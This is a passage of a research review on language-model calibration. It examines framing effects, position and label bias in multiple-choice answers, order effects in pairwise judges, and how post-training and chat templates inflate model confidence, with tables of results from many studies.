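The signed column shows the shift that framing produces. Qwen's stated probability was 5.4 points higher when it was asked about X directly than when it was asked about the opposite. In the token probabilities, the shift was much larger and went the other way, because the model tended to answer "no" to everything. It rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. The stated and token probabilities thus have opposite biases on the same questions, and correcting one would not correct the other.

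Random variation can't explain the result. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, and its answers differed between framings about five times as much as variation between repeats alone would produce. Two of the labels express a negative, which makes "not contradiction" a double negative, but Jev was still more consistent than Qwen's token probabilities when those labels were excluded.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found a bias toward low numbers in forecasting. A model's probabilities for an event and its reversal, such as a candidate becoming or not becoming president, added up to well below 100%. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's pairs added up to almost exactly 100%. The size and direction of the framing effect therefore seem to depend on the model, the task and how the probability is read.

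An inconsistency is also more serious when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For forecasts s for a statement and n for its negation, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) divides the gap between s + n and 1 by the square root of s(1 − s) + n(1 − n), plus a small constant. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss a sum of 100% by 10 points, as do forecasts of 2% and 88%, but the second pair scores about twice as badly. A 10-point error matters more when deciding whether a risk is 2% or 12% than when deciding whether it is 40% or 50%.

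Dai and Wang tested what they call "negation framing", but they reversed the scale instead of the question, so the low end meant certainty and the high end meant no confidence. GPT-5.2's ratio of meta-d' to d' on MMLU fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0–100 scale. The ratio has flaws, but a model that had missed the reversal would have scored far worse, because it would have given its highest numbers to its best answers. The result resembles the experiment in which students rated their chance of being wrong and showed no change in overconfidence. However, Dai and Wang do not report average confidence, so their result shows only that the model could follow the instruction, not whether its overconfidence changed.

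### More options on the list

Models in one experiment became less confident and usually better calibrated when they had more options to choose from. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) drew lists of different lengths from a pool of 60 possible answers and read confidence from the models' probabilities. Accuracy and confidence both fell as the lists grew, but confidence generally fell faster, which reduced calibration error until the lists reached 15 to 20 options. In two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and BERT, accuracy fell faster at first, so calibration worsened before it improved.

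Simple arithmetic could produce the usual pattern. Suppose confidence is an option's share of the total probability on the list. If two options have weights of 6 and 2, the first gets 75%. Adding two options with weights of 1 each reduces that to 60%. Every added option lowers this share, but accuracy falls only if an added option outweighs the right one. The selection effect, which grows with the number of options, works in the opposite direction, but in most of these models it was evidently too weak to offset the falling share. Stated confidence may not follow the same pattern, because a model that writes "90%" does not have to divide probability among the options.

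A similar division occurs when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B was right more often on such questions but less confident by most measures. If a model names each of three correct cities 30% of the time, it is right 90% of the time, but its confidence measured by agreement among its answers is about 30%, so the format makes it look underconfident.

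Asking about options one at a time has the reverse effect in Jev. Li and colleagues found that when each of three labels had its own question, Jev's probabilities summed to 114%, an average of 38% per label instead of the 33% that coherence requires. A question that lists all three labels together forces the sum to 100%. People's probabilities also sum to more than 100% when they judge three or more alternatives separately, but Qwen's token probabilities did not. Neither model reproduced a related human tendency to give an event a higher probability when the question spells out its parts. Describing the alternative as "either Y or Z" instead of "not X" did not raise the probability that either model gave it.

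## Experiments on models: the order and labels of the options

Listing the same four cities in a different order gives a model no new information, so its confidence in each city should stay the same. If the reported confidence changes, the format has distorted it, which is the first link in the suspected chain.

Such a change can come from position bias, where a model favors an option because of its place in the list, or from label bias, where it favors the option because of its letter. In an ordinary list, each place always has the same letter, starting with A. A "slot" below means a place together with its usual letter.

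### How a preferred slot becomes false confidence

Suppose a model multiplies its belief in each option by a weight for the slot, then rescales the results to sum to 100%:

confidence in an option = (slot weight × belief) ÷ (sum of slot weight × belief over all options).

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the first slot and 0.2 for each of the other three. A model that would otherwise assign four options equal probability then gives 40% to whichever comes first, picks it, and is right 25% of the time. Rotating the list so that each option appears in each slot once gives every option 40% once and 20% three times, which averages to the correct 25%.

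If the model instead believes one option is 90% likely, the slot hardly affects its confidence, which is 95% when that option comes first and 87% when it comes later. The table extends the example to other beliefs, assuming that the beliefs are calibrated, that the other three options are equally likely, and that the most likely option appears equally often in each slot.

| Belief in the likeliest option | Confidence when it is first | Confidence when it is elsewhere | Share right | Average overconfidence |
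|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (all equal) | 40% | 40%, in the first option | 25% | +15 points |
| 30% | 46% | 38%, in the first option | 25% | +15 points |
| 50% | 67% | 43% | 50% | −1 point |
| 70% | 82% | 64% | 70% | −2 points |
| 90% | 95% | 87% | 90% | −1 point |

When the model's belief in an answer is below 40%, the preferred slot determines which option it chooses, and its reported confidence includes the slot's influence as if that were knowledge. Above 40%, the model chooses the same option wherever it appears. Its confidence is then too high when that option is in the preferred slot and too low when it is in any of the other three, and these errors nearly cancel on average. A preferred slot therefore causes overconfidence mainly by changing the choice, much as the selection effect does.

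Models change their answers mostly where they are unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 questions, with the options in eight different orders, and read the token probabilities of the four letters. The smaller model gave different answers in 72% of pairs of orders where the two leading options were closest in probability, and in none where they were furthest apart. This check is partly circular, because a narrow lead is by definition easy to overturn. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern in 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, even among questions that a model got wrong in every order.

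### Telling letters from positions

The simplest design puts the right answer at A on every question, then at B, C and D, and compares the four accuracies. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% with the right answer at A and 41.2% with it at D. GPT-3.5 did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). This design measures the combined effect of an option's letter and position but can't separate the two.

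To separate label bias from position bias, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters independently of the options, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, and any remaining preference for a letter is label bias. They also removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, which leaves only position bias. The table gives GPT-3.5's results on MMLU. Unevenness is the standard deviation, in points, of its accuracy across the letters or positions of the right answer.

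| Labels | Unevenness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

For GPT-3.5, both tests point to label bias. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause in most of their 20 models, while position bias was irregular. However, removing the letters also changes how the model answers. For the open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of each option's full text, a method that could itself be less sensitive to order. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased unevenness on some benchmarks, so the two biases may have been acting in opposite directions.

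Later evidence points to a larger role for position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the options from a Ukrainian judges' exam without the questions. Some models avoided the first slot, and relabeling the options with Cyrillic letters or digits hardly changed this. The result fits both position bias and label bias, since "A" and "1" both mark the start of a list. Zheng and colleagues had made nearly the same change and took the persistence of the bias as support for label bias. Shuffling the labels is a better test because "A" no longer always marks the first option.

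Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, studied models that write multiple-choice questions rather than answer them. The models put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. In this task, labels seem to reduce the position bias instead of causing it.

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) tested removing labels and shuffling options on Claude 3 Haiku, separately and together. Each change made the model's choices more even across slots, and the combination made them the most even. But the combination also cut accuracy from 67.6% to 23.8%, which is below random guessing. Either change alone lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, so a fault in matching answers to options seems more likely than a real loss of ability.

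### From large gaps to smaller ones

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported accuracy gaps of about 13% to 75% in GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Each gap compares accuracy under the most and least helpful orders of the options, which they found for each question using the right answer. A model that always answers A would score 100% with the most helpful orders and 0% with the least helpful. The gaps therefore show how many answers reordering can change, but not how much a typical order lowers accuracy.

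Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. All of the models were biased toward the answer labeled "A", even when "A" could appear anywhere in the list. Averaged over orders, the base models' probabilities were almost even across the answers. This is close to the first row of the slot-weight table, since most of what looked like a belief about the answer came from the order and the labels.

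Current models show smaller gaps on average. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to MMLU questions in each of the four answer slots. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in points, between each model's best and worst slots, with extended thinking turned off.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
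|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, and turning on the thinking mode reduced it further in DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the gap returned in languages other than English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English.

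Models differ in which answer slot they favor. Khan and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B gave 40% of its answers to D, while Qwen3-1.7B leaned slightly toward A. Reducing the smaller model's weights to 4 bits each shifted its preference to A, which then got 78% of its answers. In Tang and colleagues' tests of models writing questions, Llama models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which randomized the order of five answers, Claude chose the first slot in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. A correction measured on one model is therefore unlikely to suit another.

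A small gap between slots also doesn't mean that order has stopped mattering. Ok and colleagues proved that, when every option appears equally often in every slot,

unevenness of all answers = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness of the answers to those questions.

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the share of answers each slot gets. Suppose reordering the options changes a model's answer on 40% of questions, and those answers go 40% to A and 20% each to B, C and D. If the remaining answers are spread evenly, A gets 31% of all answers. If the changing answers were spread evenly too, every slot would get 25% and the model would look unbiased, even though reordering would still change its answer on 40% of questions.

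### Confidence when the order changes

Most of these experiments measure accuracy or choices, but two also measure calibration when the options are reordered, one using token probabilities and the other using stated confidence. Khan and colleagues compared the token probability of the top letter in a single order of the options with the average over four rotations.

| Model and method | Confidence | Share right | ECE | AUROC |
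|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, one order | 67.6% | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, four orders | 57.9% | 54.7% | 0.032 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one order | 91.4% | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, four orders | 79.7% | 71.3% | 0.084 | 0.796 |

Averaging reduced each model's overconfidence by about 15 points. Roughly 10 of these points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one came from lower confidence, and the rest came from better accuracy.

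A fixed preference for one slot explains few of these changes in the larger model. Its answers differed in 28% of the pairs of orders compared, yet the slot it chose most often got only 29% of its answers. Most of the changes must therefore depend on the question. Averaging over orders still helps, because it lowers the probability of an option that wins in only some of them. But it lowers confidence whether or not the model was overconfident. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-0.6B went from 33 points of overconfidence in one order to almost 9 points of underconfidence after averaging.

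Stated confidence, by contrast, can change little when the options are reordered. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, which reasons before answering, 1,502 MMLU questions with the options in four rotated orders, and sampled five answers per order. After they subtracted the variation between repeated samples, the model's stated confidence in its answers varied across orders with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, and it was stable even when the answer changed.

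| Answer across the four orders | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Answer changes with the order | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Same answer, wrong | 88.9% | 4.4% |

(The shares are not exactly 100% and 0% because the groups use the majority answer in each order, and individual samples can differ from it.)

When reordering the options changes this model's answer, its reported confidence barely changes. It reports about 85% for whichever answer it gives, which is incoherent because two rival answers can't both be 85% likely. A linear readout of the model's internal activity reflected some of the uncertainty, giving 57% on these questions.

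Asking in several orders can therefore reveal uncertainty that the stated number doesn't reflect. In Khan and colleagues' models, the share of orders in which the model's answer matched the averaged answer separated right from wrong answers about as well as averaged token probability did (AUROC 0.71 and 0.80). This method needs only the answers, so it also works on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. But it can't detect errors like those in the last row of the table, where the answers are wrong in every order.

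### Averaging over orders, or removing the slot weights

Averaging over every order takes 24 passes through the model for four options and 120 for five. Averaging over rotations takes only one pass per option. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that rotation cancels position bias exactly if each slot adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability. If each slot instead multiplies belief by a fixed weight, as in the slot-weight example, the cancellation is only approximate, and the belief of 90% comes out as 89%. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescaling would recover 90% exactly.

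Rotation doesn't remove every effect of order, because each option keeps the same neighbors except where the list wraps around. Khan and colleagues averaged over the four rotations of a list and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed list. The top answer still differed between the two averages on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B.

PriDe, the method Zheng and colleagues proposed, costs much less. It uses the same multiplication as the slot-weight example and works in three steps:

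1. Run all rotations on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions.
2. For each slot, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option has visited the slot once, so the differences in content cancel and the slot's weight remains.
3. Ask each remaining question once, divide each option's probability by the weight of its slot, and rescale.

In the example, dividing 40, 20, 20 and 20 by the weights gives 25% for each option. With four options and a 5% sample, the method takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 passes per question, compared with 4 for rotation. It needs token probabilities and assumes that the slot weights don't depend on how the options are ordered. It also applies the average weights from the sample to all the remaining questions.

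Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy gap between best and worst slots | Share of questions whose answer changes with order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions wrong in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | baseline | baseline | baseline |
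| PriDe | 9.6 points | almost unchanged | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 points | about a third lower | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 points | about a third lower | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe spreads the answers that change with option order more evenly across the labels, but they still change almost as often. This suggests that it would correct less of the overconfidence than averaging does in models like Qwen3-1.7B, where most changes don't follow a fixed preference. The two-pass method makes answers more stable, but often because the model chooses the same wrong option each time. Agreement between orders is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct after this kind of processing.

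### Order effects in models that compare two responses

Developers can use a model to supply preference labels, so order effects in its judgments also bear on the second link, the trainer's preference. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. Each pair contained a plan from a published paper and a copy into which the researchers had inserted a flaw. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

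Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound plan about 66% of the time in a single order, but it picked the sound plan in both orders for only 43% of pairs. So it was right in exactly one order for about 46% of pairs, picking the same position both times. The same calculation gives somewhat less than a fifth for Claude Opus 5, which was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary comparisons, because the researchers removed pairs that some models solved easily in both orders.

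When models were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound plan first. Opus 4.6's explanation correctly identified the flaw in 92% of these cases, so the models weren't just picking whichever plan came first. Several models also reported lower confidence when the sound plan came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders. This effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported "high" confidence every time.

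In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the commercial model Jev reversed its verdict on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another when the order of the items changed. Repeating identical requests changed the verdict only 1.4% of the time, so random variation can't explain most of the reversals. Jev leaned toward the second item in the first study but had almost no average lean in the other.

If replies appear in random order, order effects weaken any preference a judge has for confident replies but don't create one. Suppose a judge picks the more confident of two replies 60% of the time when deciding on content, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If the judge instead decides by order in 46% of comparisons, the more confident reply wins about 55% of all comparisons and the fitted difference falls to 0.22. But if the more confident reply always comes first and the judge always favors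 the first reply when deciding by order, it wins 78% of comparisons and the difference rises to 1.29. A fixed order can therefore reward confidence by accident, for example if the developer always lists a new model's replies first and that model happens to sound more confident.

Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts change with the order, but it doubles the cost. It may still be a better use of the money than repeating the same order. According to a review in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier experiment compared the two approaches on the same budget, with GPT-4 as the judge. Agreement was 62.5% when the researchers varied the order and 60.9% when they only repeated the question.

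## Models compared before and after post-training

The third link in the suspected chain is that training inflates models' confidence. If it does, a finished assistant should be more overconfident than its base model. Several teams have found this in token probabilities. Evidence of this in stated confidence is weaker, and most comparisons can't show which part of post-training is responsible.

### Early observations and the temperature correction

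A base model's calibration also depends on the format of the question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Adding five worked examples improved calibration. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

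As a quick experiment, they also tested versions of these models after RLHF. The token probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. (The paper shows this in charts and gives no ECE.) Temperature, T, is a setting that flattens a model's probabilities:

new probability is proportional to (old probability)^(1/T).

If a model gives New York 95% and Rome 5%, the odds are 19 to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, they become 19^0.4, or about 3.2 to 1, which gives New York 76%. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is ahead, so this correction works only if training has exaggerated the gaps between options. Kadavath and colleagues expected this exaggeration because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive training might do damage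 that no temperature could correct.

Later results were less encouraging. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) fitted a single temperature to each of four open assistants, which removed only 42% to 60% of the expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. Adjusting the temperature also does little to correct the confidence that models express in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt even at the maximum temperature.

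OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described the same loss of calibration after RLHF. But a model can lose calibration in post-training and still be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on US medical exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

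### Separating tuning from the chat template

Assistants usually receive questions in a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the template's effect separately from the effect of tuning. They gave MMLU questions to the base and tuned versions of six open models and read the token probabilities of the four answer letters. The tuned models got each question twice, once as the plain text given to the base models and once in the chat template.

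| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
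| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning alone raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points (0.131). Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The template accounted for about half of the total rise in ECE in the two Llama models but almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. Because the model and the questions are the same with and without the template, its effect is direct evidence that format changes a model's confidence, although the wording of the request also changed slightly.

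According to the paper, these scores cover all four options, but some are too high for that. If the four probabilities sum to at most 100%, a question adds at most 0.5 to the Brier score when the model's answer is wrong and 0.25 when it is right. Gemma 3 4B answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, so its score could be at most about 0.35, but the reported score is 0.416. Scoring only the chosen letter would explain the figures.

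Under that scoring, a model certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% wrong and had an ECE of 0.421, so it must have given almost every answer a probability near 100%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B were nearly as extreme. The Llama models were less overconfident, with ECEs about half their shares of wrong answers.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate roughly how much confidence changed. If the tuned models' calibration error was all overconfidence, their average confidence in plain text was about 91%, the sum of their accuracy and their ECE. The base models' average was at most 74%. Tuning therefore raised confidence by about 17 points or more, while accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

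### Calibrated base models that know little about their answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked about each option separately, including the wrong ones. The table gives the results for P(True), the confidence measured with a true-or-false question. The baseline Brier score is 0.1875, which a model gets by always saying 25%.

| Model | ECE, base | Brier, base | ECE, tuned with template | Brier, tuned with template |
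|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.318 | 0.317 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE of the base models, but its Brier score is almost exactly what it would get by always answering 25%. Its P(True) barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, although it picks the right letter on half of the questions. Gemma 3 27B does only slightly better. Llama 3.1 70B is the only base model here that is both well calibrated and informative. Qwen3 30B is informative, but its confidence is too high or too low by 13 points on average.

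A badly calibrated model can be more informative than a well-calibrated one. By Murphy's decomposition, the Brier score here is 0.1875 plus the calibration term minus the resolution term. The calibration term is at least the square of the ECE, or 0.036 for Llama 3.1 8B, so that model's Brier score of 0.193 implies a resolution term of at least 0.031. For Gemma 3 4B, the same calculation gives a minimum of about zero. Someone who knew how to rescale the Llama model's reports could learn something from them, even though its ECE is nine times that of the Gemma model.

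These differences affect what counts as damage from training. Gemma 3 4B had the largest rise in ECE, at 0.63. Its tuned version gave options an average probability of about 90%, so tuning and the template mostly replaced low probabilities for every answer with high ones. Llama 3.1 70B gave better probabilities before tuning. Its Brier score was 0.099 before tuning, 0.103 after tuning in plain text, and 0.183 in the chat template. Nearly all of the increase in Brier score therefore came from the template, though ECE rose about as much with tuning as with the template.

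When the models had to state their confidence, the base versions were already poorly calibrated. The table shows average ECE.

| Reading | Base | Tuned with template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Verbal category | 0.34 | 0.50 |

With stated percentages, only the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a better Brier score than always saying 25%, and no model did with verbal categories. Base models have had no preference training, so it can't have caused their errors. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* suggested that models may imitate the way people express confidence, and training on ordinary text would be enough for that. The unfamiliar task may also be part of the problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) from base models was poorly calibrated without worked examples but well calibrated with twenty. Still, both kinds of stated confidence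 were less well calibrated after post-training in all six models.

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probability in tuned models. For GPT-4's answers to trivia questions, the ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for token probability. They concluded that asking for a number undoes some of the damage RLHF does to token probabilities. Stated confidence is much worse calibrated in the table, but that doesn't contradict their finding. They scored only the answer the model gave, whereas the table also counts agreement with three wrong options per question.

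### Stated confidence before and after preference training

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers have to compare an assistant with the instruction-tuned model it started from, rather than with the base model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and for Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA, then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. In both pairs, the ratings were spread fairly widely before preference training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

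The higher ratings would be justified if accuracy had risen as much. Leng and colleagues give accuracy and ECE on the same questions for four other pairs of models. The table also estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, on the assumption that the models were overconfident at every level of confidence.

| Model and method | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Estimated confidence, before → after |
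|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 93% → 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 55.3% → 68.7% | 0.391 → 0.301 | 94% → 99% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 77.4% → 77.5% | 0.163 → 0.177 | 94% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 77.4% → 76.8% | 0.163 → 0.177 | 94% → 95% |

Confidence rose in all four pairs, by 1 to 4 points. Accuracy rose more than confidence in the Llama models, so they became less overconfident. Accuracy hardly changed in the Mistral models, and their overconfidence rose by a little over 1 point. The instruction-tuned models were already about 93% confident, so most of the overconfidence was present before preference training.

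Results on other questions were similarly mixed. After standard PPO, ECE rose on five of the six question sets for Mistral 7B with direct answers but fell on four of the six for Llama 3 8B, although the paper's summary is that standard PPO made calibration worse. Ratings were nearly useless for identifying errors both before and after training. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.59 in every row of the table, little better than guessing.

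The prompts in these standard PPO runs included no request for confidence ratings, so any effect on the ratings must have carried over from rewards for ordinary responses. This may explain why the effect was small.

### Instruction tuning, preference training or the loss function

Most released pairs are a base model and a finished assistant, separated by several stages of training. Xiao and colleagues note that the official Llama 3.1 8B has no clearly separate versions for pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training. The tuning effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured could therefore come from any stage. A few open projects publish a model after each stage, and some researchers have trained the stages themselves, but the results differ on which stage does the harm.

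| Models | Reading | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Token probability | Worse | PPO: no significant further change |
| Mistral 7B | Agreement among sampled answers | Better than after DPO | DPO: much worse |
| Llama 3 8B, Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence | Starting point | PPO and DPO: mostly better |
| Mistral 7B, Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence | Starting point | PPO and DPO: slightly worse on CommonsenseQA |

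The first row comes from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned LLaMA 7B on two datasets of instructions and responses, and measured calibration on general text, facts and MMLU. Tuning on Alpaca, which an OpenAI model wrote, harmed calibration more than tuning on OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. The first pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU. Further passes through the data generally made calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are less varied.

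They then trained the Alpaca model with PPO for three passes and found no significant further harm to its calibration. This is only weak evidence that PPO is harmless in general, because the model was already badly calibrated when PPO began. To save computing power, they also used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of new ones. Their instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA limits the damage to calibration, so it may have done the same during PPO.

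In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in three models from one Mistral 7B lineage. They grouped each model's possible answers by meaning and used the resulting probabilities as its confidence. The base and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

They explain the difference by the loss function. Base models and instruction-tuned models learn by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the text that actually came next, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the training text continues with "New York" 70% of the time and "Rome" 30% of the time. If the model gives "New York" a probability p, its average loss is

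−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

If "New York" is correct 70% of the time, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 70%. The loss is 0.61 there and 1.39 at 99%, so training on it pushes an overconfident model back toward 70%. DPO's loss does not have its minimum at the true frequency, so a mild preference can move "New York" from 70% to 99%, as in the earlier example.

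A proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration after instruction tuning, though. It rewards a model for matching the training responses, which may be right less often than the model's confidence in them implies. Training several times on a small data set can also teach the model to reproduce particular responses with near certainty. So the harm that Zhu and colleagues found is compatible with this explanation.

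Xiao and colleagues attribute the assistants' poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model favors the preferred response more strongly than people do. For example, if people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, a collapsed model gives it more than 60% of the pair's combined probability. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. The four assistants they tested had ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201. Further tuning on 3,000 questions paired with their correct answers reduced the ECEs to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy.

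The repair shows that the damage is reversible, but it doesn't show which stage caused it, because training on correct answers should improve calibration in any case. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B assistant, which showed "decent" calibration in their tests. Their sample is therefore a poor guide to how large the problem is in preference-trained models generally.

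A base model can also help calibrate the assistant trained from it, even when the correct answers are unknown. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used base models' confidence to adjust that of assistants. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with instruction tuning and DPO, this cut the ECE on medical exam questions from 0.252 to 0.054. The method also worked with models from different companies. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070. Much of the information needed for calibration is therefore available before post-training, whichever later stage distorts the probabilities.

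### Results for 2026 models

Outsiders can usually test only the finished versions of the leading commercial models of 2026, so they can measure the models' calibration but not how post-training changed it. Most of the available results, including Kale's for GPT-5.4 and Dai and Wang's for Gemini 3.1 Pro, use formats in which the model chooses an answer and then reports its confidence.

Most of the evidence on base models comes from comparing token probabilities, a method that is hard to extend to models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes "C", its reasoning has usually already reached C, so the letter's probability can be close to 100% even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different answer. Repeating the whole attempt several times and counting how often the answers agree would capture more of that uncertainty. But Nakkiran and colleagues predict that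 step-by-step reasoning can make models poorly calibrated by this measure too, even base models. They expect good calibration only where a model can easily learn to predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation.

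## What reward models and human raters prefer

The most direct tests of whether graders prefer the more confident reply, the second link in the suspected chain, have used reward models. In these tests, the models score each reply separately, which avoids the order effects that distort side-by-side judgments.

### The same response with a high or a low number

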